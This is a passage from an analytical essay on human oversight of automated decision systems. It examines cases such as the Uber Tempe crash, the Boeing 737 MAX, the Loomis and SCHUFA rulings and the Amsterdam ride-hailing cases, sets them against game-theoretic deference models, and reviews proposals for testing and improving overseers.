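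Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed a certain sequence of commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error implying it hadn't, so the technician delivered another. The lawsuits and the press blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had months to examine the machine before the story became public.

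Complete ignorance may protect an operator from blame better than partial knowledge does. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong, which made it easy to say afterwards that they should have known what it was. However, Elish chose a handful of famous cases and studied mainly how the American press covered them, leaving legal liability aside. The article shows that misplaced blame occurs, but not how often it occurs or whether courts agree with the newspapers.

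### Liable, but not in control

*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) extends the argument from cockpits to offices. Wagner calls a system "quasi-automated" if it includes a human only to rubber-stamp decisions it would otherwise make alone.

Wagner gives the example of police software that combines airline booking records with social media data to estimate which passengers might be criminals. Officers can in theory ignore a recommendation to search someone. But the police also use searches to test the software's predictions, so an officer who skips one spoils the test. If a search turns out to be a mistake, the officer is personally liable, while no legal framework covers the software's developers. Wagner also cites an average of 12 seconds for an EU border guard to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, but that figure is for border checks in general. The example is plausible but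 thinly supported, because the claim that officers almost always follow the software's leads is based on conversations with people who know the work.

The contractors who review posts for Facebook are another example. They are badly paid, have a few seconds for each item, and see only what an algorithm has selected. Wagner suggests they are there partly to make it look as though people are in charge.

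Limits on "solely" automated decisions can stop applying once a person takes part, so an organisation can benefit from a human reviewer even if nobody blames that person for anything. A benefits office, for example, could avoid the limits by involving an official who never makes a noticeable mistake or faces a complaint.

Wagner proposes seven signs for telling quasi-automation from real human judgment: the time available, the person's qualifications, how much liability they bear, the support they receive, how far they must adapt to the system, their access to all the relevant information, and their authority to change the outcome. The list covers more than Article 14 because it includes both time and information. The last sign is less convincing because Wagner treats rare disagreement with the machine as a sign of insufficient authority, but a low override rate is weak evidence of that by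 itself.

Wagner objects more broadly that the law tends to hold either the human or the machine responsible when both shaped the decision. Aviation offers a partial alternative. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting civil aviation incidents calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff face punishment for gross negligence and wilful violations, but not for acts in keeping with their training and experience. This is meant to get people to report problems, including the ones they caused.

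### The Uber test car

A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors had not yet charged anyone over the death when Elish's article appeared. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the final seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

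| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a curve, bringing Herzberg within an attentive driver's usual field of view |
| 1.2 seconds | The software registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
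| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez starts to steer left |

The alarm left Vasquez a fifth of a second, too little time to react. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal's online pages, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash. On those figures, preventing it did not require an instant response. The harder demand was to keep watching a car that nearly always drove itself properly.

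Uber's engineers had made failing to meet that demand more dangerous. Their software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict her path. They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes during self-driving, so that Uber's and Volvo's systems would not interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its automatic brakes alone prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

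A warning alone might not have been enough. In the simulation, Volvo's warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, but earlier in the same trip Vasquez had needed 3 seconds to take control after an alert that the self-driving system was disengaging. One response is weak evidence of how quickly she would react in an emergency, but it suggests that automatic braking was the more valuable safeguard, since it didn't depend on her.

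Unlike the benefits official who sees only a score, Vasquez could get independent information by looking at the road. She was looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a video throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

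In the deference models, a human who can observe something does observe it, so the models do not cover this failure. The NTSB called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poorer monitoring by people who supervise automation. The research it reviewed found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had cameras in its cars to film the operators, but supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings, and the company had stopped sending a second employee in each car.

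The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal fault. Prosecutors treated Vasquez and Uber very differently. Polk, a county attorney from outside Tempe's county, reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, gave no reasons, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

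Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) imposed three years of supervised probation from 28 July 2023. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, as Meyer (2019) reported.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. She had the evidence and the power to prevent the death, but she wasn't looking for most of the last six seconds, so she bears some of the blame. It is much harder to defend giving a criminal penalty to her alone. Uber chose to rely on a person for a task that people do badly, disabled automatic braking that would probably have saved Herzberg, and did little to check whether the person was doing the task.

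### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software Boeing had added to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. In each crash, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down (findings of a congressional inquiry, summarised in Fortune, 2020).

The pilots had the power to override MCAS but knew little about it. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, Good Morning America reported. Boeing also removed a cockpit alert for MCAS that had been in an early design, according to DeFazio and Larsen, two of the members of Congress who led the inquiry. The pilots instead faced several other alarms at once, and the combination did not prompt them to carry out the correct procedure immediately, according to NTSB findings quoted in Aerospace America.

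They also probably had less time than they needed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation, and described the delay as potentially catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The second crew had more information, because Boeing and the US aviation regulator had circulated the override procedure after the first crash, but their aircraft also crashed.

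Boeing and Uber both counted on a person reacting as expected as part of their safety designs. The NTSB found that the accident pilots did not respond as the 737 MAX's safety assessments had assumed. It also found that official guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alarms might affect a crew. A provider could make the same mistake under Article 14 by listing "the overseer will notice" as a safeguard that nobody tests.

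At first, some of the blame went to the pilots. In April 2019 Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said that in some cases they had not completely followed the procedures. Attention moved to Boeing after investigators obtained its design records and internal messages. As at the time of the Therac-25 lawsuits, there was detailed evidence of what the manufacturer had done, which the operators plainly could not have known.

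Boeing was much harder to hold responsible in court than to blame in public. US prosecutors charged it in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving regulators, not with causing the deaths. They agreed to defer the case, but decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. A judge rejected a plea deal that December. The government then made a new deal not to prosecute and asked the court to drop the charge, which the court did in November 2025, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

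Under that deal, Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures (PBS, 2025). The judge, Reed O'Connor, said he had no authority to refuse, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Insurance Journal, 2026). An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May. The only individual prosecutors charged, a Boeing technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022.

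Boeing paid a great deal of money and its reputation suffered badly, so the pilots did not end up as its crumple zone. But the 346 deaths led to no criminal conviction, while the death in Tempe led to one. Though the comparison is rough because the charges and courts were different, it suggests one reason an operator is easier to hold criminally responsible than a company. A prosecutor can point to one person who looked away at a known moment, while a company's failure consists of many decisions by many people over several years.

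### Why accidents are a biased sample

Investigators studied these cases because the overseer failed. If Vasquez had looked up two seconds earlier and braked, Herzberg would have crossed the road and there would have been no government investigation. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving the company's self-driving test cars in the preceding year and a half. In one of them, an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The list includes that intervention only because of the collision.

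Companies can record successful interventions. Uber's operators could press an icon marked "Critical" after taking over in a dangerous situation, so the company presumably had some count of them. Such a count would need checking, because an operator can take over when there was no danger. But without any such figures, a collection of accidents can't show what share of errors overseers catch. Elish notes that flying has become much safer with automation, but that improvement doesn't show how much the pilots contributed, so it can't establish that oversight works either.

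An accident can disprove a claim that a safeguard always works and show in detail how the safeguard failed. Court rulings, like accidents, are a selected group, since most people affected by a bad decision never sue. Their one advantage over accident reports is that a judge has to decide whether a particular kind of human involvement is good enough.

### Loomis and the judge's discretion

In *State v. Loomis*, which Green criticises, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted human discretion as a sufficient safeguard. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three measures, and he was sentenced to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, and that the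 scores described groups of offenders rather than him.

The court replied that Loomis could at least check the answers and criminal records that went into the scores. It ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in a sentence. Reports must also carry written warnings to judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had validated them for Wisconsin's population, that some studies raised questions about whether they disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk, and that the makers did not develop the tool for sentencing.

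A judge learns from the warnings that a score may be wrong, but not how to check whether a particular score is. The warnings resemble the notice about automation bias that a provider might display under Article 14. Even the judges who wrote the rule had trouble understanding the tool. One of them, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

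*Loomis* is closer to Wagner's argument than to a moral crumple zone, because the sentencing judge's discretion made the use of a secret tool lawful and nobody blamed the judge. The judge had other evidence, including the facts of the offence and Loomis's record, which is more than many overseers have. But the court did not require anyone to show that judges use such evidence to correct the scores.

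### SCHUFA and the score as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, gave the bank a low score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. The company explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the banks made the decisions.

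SCHUFA knew how its credit score worked but said it had not decided anything. If the court had accepted that argument, no one would have owed the applicant an explanation, because the bank that made the decision did not know how the score worked. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan.

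This ruling puts the duty on the party that has the knowledge, which is the opposite of a crumple zone. It is still uncertain how much reliance on the score counts as "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with the score would not settle the question. The wording also concerns contracts, so applying the ruling to a firm that sells fraud scores to a benefits office would take a further step, although the reasoning seems to fit.

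In February 2025 the same court decided the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile-phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must let an authority or court weigh the competing interests. Such an explanation could help a claimant spot a wrong record that the overseer may have had no means of noticing.

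### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal closely examined the work of human reviewers, which neither of those cases had required. The disputes were between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud that its software had detected. Uber said this was not automated decision-making because staff in its Kraków office had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted that argument in 2021.

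The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions. In the Ola case, it also ordered the company to give drivers more information about its automated decisions, including pay deductions.

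For overseers who lack information, the most important part of this is that the drivers had no chance to respond. A driver accused of faking trips may be able to explain an odd route or a cancelled ride, but the fraud software can't collect that explanation. Without the drivers' explanations, the reviewers in Kraków had little besides the records that had triggered the suspicion. The court did not blame the reviewers for this, but held the company to account for failing to prove that their review was real. A company can prove that only if it keeps evidence of who the reviewers are and what they looked at. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues that organisations should set criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character.

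In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed in all its aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and calls for legal mechanisms that go beyond putting humans in the loop. This conclusion is too harsh if it includes the drivers' case, because they used the right to make Uber explain itself, even though they could not make its reviewers more competent. Still, they needed a lawsuit and an appeal to establish that a review Uber's lawyers described as human had hardly been one.

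## Where the models and the evidence agree and clash

In the deference models, the machine chooses whether to consult a human after observing something about the case. Under an oversight mandate, the legislator makes part of that choice before any particular case arises. As Laux and Ruschemeier describe the AI Act, the provider then builds a system that allows the required intervention, and the deployer finds someone to carry it out. They too act before any particular case arises.

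### How a mandate restricts the machine's choice

A rule that a person must approve every decision corresponds to a machine that always waits. If the human and the machine have the same payoffs, such a rule can't improve on their best plan, because always waiting was already one of the plans available to them. In the File Deletion Game, by Garber and colleagues, the rule would lower the expected payoff from 1.75 to 1.

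Most of Article 14 requires only that a person can intervene, so Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, goes too far in interpreting it as a rule of this kind, under which the human always makes the decision. Baum and Laux call required approval a gate and the ability to intervene a switch, and illustrate the difference with two neighbouring levels on an established scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless a human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If a benefits office's computer suggested stopping a claimant's payments and nobody opened the file, the case would stay undecided at level 5, but the claimant would lose the payments at level 6.

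| Rule | Example | Counterpart in the models |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve every decision | AI Act, Article 14(5), on biometric matches | The machine always waits |
| A person must be able to reject or stop any decision | AI Act, Article 14(4) | Mostly missing, because the human can't stop a machine that acts without asking |
| A person must reconsider a decision on request | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | None, because nobody can appeal |

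In the File Deletion Game, the human cannot stop the machine when it acts without asking. The best plan is for the machine to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. If the human could stop the legacy code before it ran, a human who knew the plan could tell from the absence of a question that the code was legacy, and would stop it on version 2.0, where running it loses 1. The expected payoff would rise from 1.75 to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the same as if the machine could show the human the code. A power to stop the machine can therefore be valuable even when the machine is right not to ask for approval. However, the human has to be watching to use that power, and the test driver in the Uber crash was not watching.

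### Five predictions

The models imply five things that researchers could check against the behaviour of real overseers.

| Prediction | Evidence from people | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An overseer with nothing to add improves no decision | Several experiments, none designed to test it | Roughly right on average, but people sometimes catch errors in evidence the software also had |
| An overseer with independent information can improve decisions | Tested directly | Right, but many people use the information badly |
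| Referring some cases beats referring all, because a referral is informative | One related experiment | Suggestive only |
| More information for the overseer can reduce deference or worsen results | None that isolates the effect | Proved possible, frequency unknown |
| A warning nobody believes is worthless | Indirect | True almost by definition, but the proposed remedy is untested |

### Overseers with nothing to add

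Most experiments fit the first prediction. The HR professionals with the discriminatory system and all but the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment would generally have done better by copying the machine. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, people who saw the algorithm's score predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The participants worked from a written case file, so they probably had little to add to the algorithm's prediction.

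These overseers did worse than the model implies. Rational overseers with no information to add would have followed the machine, but these people overrode it and were often wrong.

Other results count against the prediction. London's police officers looked at the same two photographs as the facial-recognition software, and may still have rejected about half of its false matches. They could not have done so in the model, where the machine makes perfect use of whatever it observes. An office citing the model's result therefore has to show that its software comes close to that standard.

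Overseers can also have useful evidence and ignore it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2001 study in which Dhami and Ayton accurately modelled British bail decisions with simple decision trees that used only a few facts. If a risk score already includes those facts, a judge who decides this way adds no information to it, even when the case file contains more evidence.

### Overseers with independent information

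Researchers have tested the second prediction most directly. Radiologists improved slightly when they had a clinical history that the AI lacked, and Allegheny County's hotline workers, who had access to the call and the original records, corrected many faulty scores. But most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm despite the extra facts in their reports.

The judges' results are consistent with the models, which define the value of information as what someone could gain by using it well. The results still matter to legislators, who have to plan for overseers of varying skill. Giving overseers evidence makes good oversight possible, but an office still has to find out which of its officials can use that evidence.

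A simulation in *The Oversight Game* shows that an overseer may need little information. Researchers put lava in the path of a program that had learned to cross a grid. The simulated human didn't know where the program was going and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Once the two had learned when to ask and when to intervene, the program reached its goal without touching the lava. The simulated human always recognised lava, so the result can't show how well people would do. But unlike the judges, who had to work out which facts in a whole report mattered, the simulated human had one relevant fact that the program's original plan had not taken into account. In a benefits office, a phone call about a duplicated wage record may help an overseer more than ten extra pages in the file.

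### Referring some cases or all of them

Selective referral could help because, in the models, the human can infer something about a case from the fact that it was referred. It could also help by saving effort, even if the human inferred nothing from the referral.

Suppose the fraud software can single out 400 of its 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and that these contain 80 of the 100 errors. The official uses the better of the two checks described earlier, which flags 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. The check gains 224 units on those 400 files but only 31 on the rest. If reviewing a file uses up more than about 0.05 units, the office does better to leave the other 600 unreviewed. This depends on the software being able to identify the doubtful files.

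The closest experiment, in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs, all of which the AI had been too uncertain to classify. Depending on the photograph, they were told that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, both or neither. They were right 58.4% of the time when told neither and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred.

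Showing people the AI's prediction reduced their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When they saw a wrong prediction and weren't told that the AI had deferred, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is another argument against always showing reviewers the machine's output, at least in the hardest cases.

The experiment supports the third prediction only weakly. Bondi and colleagues think that people who knew the AI had deferred expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but in the models, the human learns something about the case from the fact that the machine deferred. One effect could outlast the other, since extra concentration might fade after a few months of identical messages. The researchers also used only photographs that the AI had deferred, so they couldn't compare referring some photographs with referring all of them. They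 doubt that the same pattern would hold with other data or more expert participants.

Under the researchers' rule, the AI would refer about 1% of photographs, which could cut a month's reviewing from roughly 300 hours to three at most. But they chose the rule using old answers from volunteers who had worked without the AI, and their experiment shows that people answer differently when they know an AI is involved.

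Two medical studies are consistent with the prediction, but neither tests it. In the Swedish screening trial, a person still read every image, and the chest X-ray researchers only calculated the benefit of dividing cases between radiologists and the AI.

Selective referral also has a legal problem. If the fraud software stops some claimants' payments without referring their cases to anyone, those decisions may be "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The office would then need one of the article's exceptions, even if selective referral caught more errors than human review of every case.

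### When more information makes things worse

Garber and colleagues proved the fourth prediction with invented examples. In the most extreme one, allowing the machine one more message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. They leave open whether such cases are common in practice.

A machine will defer less only if someone adjusts its plan to what the human knows. Software with a fixed threshold refers the same files whether the official is an expert or a beginner, so training the official wouldn't change the number of referrals. Deference is more likely to fall in a system that learns from its overseer's answers.

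It is also unclear how often extra information harms people who ignore what a referral implies. Extra facts seem to have made the less successful bail judges' decisions worse, but apparently because the judges misjudged those facts. Being consulted implied nothing they could have ignored, because the algorithm gave a recommendation in every case.

Xu describes another way information can do harm, which seems more likely in an office. In the model, the overseer draws correct conclusions from the evidence but weighs the possible mistakes differently from the organisation. Suppose the benefits office wants to act on any recommendation with less than a one-in-six chance of error (about 17%). The official, who fears blame for stopping an honest claimant's payments, approves only if that chance is below 12%.

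| Official's evidence about each case | What the official does | Total for the office |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approves everything, because the error rate is 10% | 400 |
| A weak check that flags 20% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones | Rejects flagged cases, where the chance of error is about 13% | 365 |
| A strong check that flags 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones | Rejects flagged cases, where the chance of error is about 57% | 655 |

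The weak check does harm because its flags raise the chance of error to a level between the two thresholds, where the official rejects but the office would approve. The strong check avoids that range. Xu proves that handing a decision to an overseer strictly benefits the organisation only if the overseer's evidence could change the decision and the organisation would make the same decision as the overseer after seeing that evidence.

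In Xu's model, an organisation that is free to decide for itself never loses from having a better-informed overseer. The benefits office could ignore an official with a weak check and keep its 400 units, but it would have to accept 365 if the law required the official to make every decision. This is a stronger argument against mandatory approval than the File Deletion Game, because it doesn't depend on the human and the machine sharing a goal. But Xu doesn't estimate how far real overseers' thresholds differ from their employers', and acknowledges that researchers find it hard to separate a person's bias from their private information.

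### Warnings that nobody believes

A warning that changes nobody's decision can't prevent harm. In Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, this removes the robot's reason to ask about the damaged bracket. Researchers need to test whether real operators disregard warnings for this reason, and whether telling them what a request means would change their behaviour. Tong proves that it would change a rational operator's behaviour but did not study people.

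There is little evidence on how people respond when a system refers a particular case to them. The warning to the HR professionals doesn't test this, because it was about their system in general, not a particular applicant. The Serengeti participants did respond to a short message about a particular photograph, so people don't ignore every referral.

Judges in Kentucky's bail reform became more lenient after a recommendation that told them nothing new, whereas a rational person in the models changes a decision only after learning something. The recommendation may have worked because it protected the judges from blame, which the models leave out. A warning could also work through blame, by making it risky for an official to approve a file the software had marked as doubtful. That might prevent some errors, but it could also lead the official to reject every marked file without reading it.

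### Failures the models leave out

Critics of oversight describe several failures that a rational overseer who shares the machine's goal would not cause. Such an overseer is sometimes wrong to override the machine, but its overrides improve outcomes on average, unlike those of most of the bail judges.

Some off-switch models allow for human error. In the model by Benavoli and colleagues, the human confuses two similar options, which is quite unlike a judge becoming harsher towards one defendant after hearing about another's violent crime. *Man and machine* reports that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when Virginia's judges departed from sentencing recommendations. An official's random errors might largely cancel out over many cases, but errors that depend on race don't cancel out for the people they disadvantage.

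A rational overseer in the models would not act on prejudice, but might still discriminate by gender if gender helped to predict the outcome and the payoff counted only accuracy. The discriminatory hiring system learned to use gender for that reason. A model excludes this only if its payoff includes a penalty for unequal treatment, and someone has to decide how large that penalty should be.

The models also leave out fatigue and the loss of skill from disuse. Models that penalize each question put to the human assume that the fortieth answer is as good as the first. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the ability to override a system decays precisely when the system is good, and that outsiders can't detect the decline from the system's outputs. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has a stake in the problem, but the point is plausible, since an overseer who rarely sees an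 error gets little practice at spotting one.

Bauer also cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The AI may still have prevented more errors than it caused, so this figure doesn't show that it made the clinicians less accurate overall.

The deference models don't support these complaints, but the complaints are compatible with the models' results about information because an office can have both problems at once.

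### Whose interests the payoff represents

Most of these models give the human and the machine the same payoff. Legislators require human oversight partly because they don't expect payoffs to be shared in practice. For example, a benefits office saves money when it stops payments and time when officials close files quickly, but the claimant suffers most of the harm from a mistake.

In the example with two thresholds, whether the official's overrides help depends on whose payoff counts. The office counts each wrongly stopped payment as a loss of 5 units, and by that standard the official with the weak check is too cautious and reduces the total by 35. Suppose the legislators think each one should count as a loss of 8, because a family may be unable to pay the rent. Approving everything would then be worth 900 − 800 = 100, and the same official, making the same decisions, would raise the total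 to 765 − 640 = 125.

Xu judges decisions by the payoff to the party that designs the algorithm and chooses whether to hand over the decision. In a benefits office, that party is the provider or the deployer. Xu's proof that mandatory approval can make this party worse off therefore does not show that it makes claimants worse off, and a legislator might accept the party's loss in order to protect claimants.

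Even *The Oversight Game*, which doesn't require identical payoffs, sets conditions that keep the players' incentives aligned. It presents these conditions as specifications that a designer can meet by setting the right penalties and interaction costs, and doesn't assume that they hold naturally. This is sensible advice for a designer who wants to protect the people affected. But a legislator has to consider a designer who would prefer not to, and so needs fines, liability or inspections to change that designer's incentives.

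The models also leave out some of the reasons people want oversight. In Garber and colleagues' game, the payoff depends only on the state of the world and on whether the action went ahead. Two procedures that always lead to the same actions therefore score the same, even if an official listens to the claimant in one and nobody does in the other. A modeller could add some value for being heard, but would need a moral or legal argument to set the amount.

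*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* points out that accuracy may not be the most important goal of a judicial system. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and notes that people affected by automated decisions often receive no notice and no real chance to challenge them. None of these games includes appeals or accountability for the result, so they can't show whether the official, the office or the provider should be liable.

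Green also points out that some critics oppose facial recognition because it expands surveillance, and would oppose it even if officers caught every false match. Effective overseers could make such a system harder to resist by removing the most obvious complaint against it. The models assume someone has already decided to use the machine, so they can't help with that decision.

### Why a less informed human is not a reason to abolish oversight

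Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal plan in which the machine never waits. A company might summarise this as "the machine need not defer to a less informed human" and conclude that overseers are pointless.

The summary misstates the result. A human can have far less information than the machine without that information being redundant. An official who has read none of a claimant's bank records but has spoken to the employer may know a fact that shows the recommendation is wrong. The result also assumes that the human and the machine share a payoff and that the machine makes no mistakes with its own data. A claimant has no reason to assume either, and a regulator would need to check both before letting the company rely on the result.

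Even where the result applies, it supports only the conclusion that the machine need not wait for approval in each case. People could still have other powers over it. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for a driver to approve or correct. A person can still adjust its sensitivity in advance. An office could likewise let its software act without approval but keep the power to suspend it, and let claimants appeal to someone who will look at new evidence.

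The result counts against using a token official as a safeguard. If the official has only the score and can't reason about it better than the software, the approval protects nobody, and the office shouldn't present it as protection. But Green, a strong critic of such arrangements, writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". The office largely decides what its officials observe. If it shows them only the score, it makes their observations redundant, and it could change that by giving them the wage records and the time to make a phone call.

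## Proposed changes to oversight rules

No rule in the AI Act clearly obliges a benefits office to give its officials the original wage records or time for a phone call. Some reformers want to improve officials' working conditions, while others want someone outside the office to check whether officials catch errors. The proposals differ in how far they would address the four complaints that overseers may lack evidence about the case, understanding of the system, time or authority.

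| Proposal | Complaints it would address |
|---|---|
| Public justification before adoption | None directly, but it could block a system whose overseers can't do the job |
| Tests of overseers | Understanding, if overseers learn their results |
| EDPS checklist | Understanding, time and authority |
| Dutch tool for meaningful intervention | All four |
| Institutionalised distrust | None directly, because it checks the overseers |
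| Limits set in advance for AI agents | Mainly time |
| Detailed records | None directly, but they could show a court what was missing |
| Selective referral with random audits | Time |

### Justification before adoption

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard for government algorithms. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show that people can oversee it.

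Green would ban some uses of algorithms, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, open evaluations. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, it could decide mostly by itself. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people would decide alone. In the remaining cases, people would also decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

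Developers would run experiments to show that oversight works, first with members of the public, because this is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor overseers after adoption, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. It would then publish its report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology.

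The proposal's main advantage is that it would require the agency to give evidence that an official catches errors before calling that official a safeguard. At present the agency needs no such evidence. Leaders would also find it harder to blame the official after an accident, because they would have signed the justification.

The experiments are the weak point of Green's proposal, because a laboratory test usually supplies all the facts in advance and so can't measure what an official would learn by calling an employer. Allegheny County's hotline workers might have done badly in such a test, because they relied partly on the call and the original records. A trial on real files, in which nobody's payments stopped until someone had checked the facts, would be fairer but slower. The proposal also covers only governments, not banks or private employers.

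### Tests of overseers

While the AI Act was still a draft, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed compulsory tests of human oversight for every high-risk use. The simplest test would compare the results of decisions made under human oversight with the results the system would have produced alone. The final Act does not require such tests.

Walter also wants overseers to learn how their past decisions turned out. In a 2022 experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback improved both. Walter expects feedback to work best where the algorithm, task, data and person stay the same. To give this feedback, the benefits office would have to find out which of the claimants it accused were honest, which it doesn't routinely do.

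Walter and Green disagree about what should follow a failed test. Walter would have the law limit or prohibit human oversight, whereas Green would generally keep the algorithm out of the decision. Green's answer seems safer for claimants, because removing a useless reviewer saves money but leaves the system's errors in place. Without the reviewer, the decision may also count as "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

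An office could also test officials during normal work by planting errors in their files. Real errors may be too rare to show what share an official catches, but planting one error a day among 40 files would provide 100 in 100 working days and take about 2.5% of the official's time. Someone would have to intercept each planted file before it affected a real person.

Planted errors can't test everything an overseer does. A duplicated wage entry is easy to plant, but a mistake that only an employer could explain is much harder, because the claimant in the file is invented and there is no employer to call. If officials knew that their managers judged them on planted errors, they might check the screen more carefully and make fewer calls.

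### Choosing a pass mark

If the law required tests, someone would have to decide what counts as passing. The share of errors caught is a poor measure by itself, because an official who rejects every recommendation catches every error. The table uses the same invented office as before, with 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Acting on a correct recommendation still gains 1 unit, and acting on a wrong one loses 5.

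| Official | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations rejected | Total for the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 400 |
| Careful | 60% | 5% | 655 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 30% | 530 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A pass mark of 75% of errors caught would fail the careful official and pass the two who do worse.

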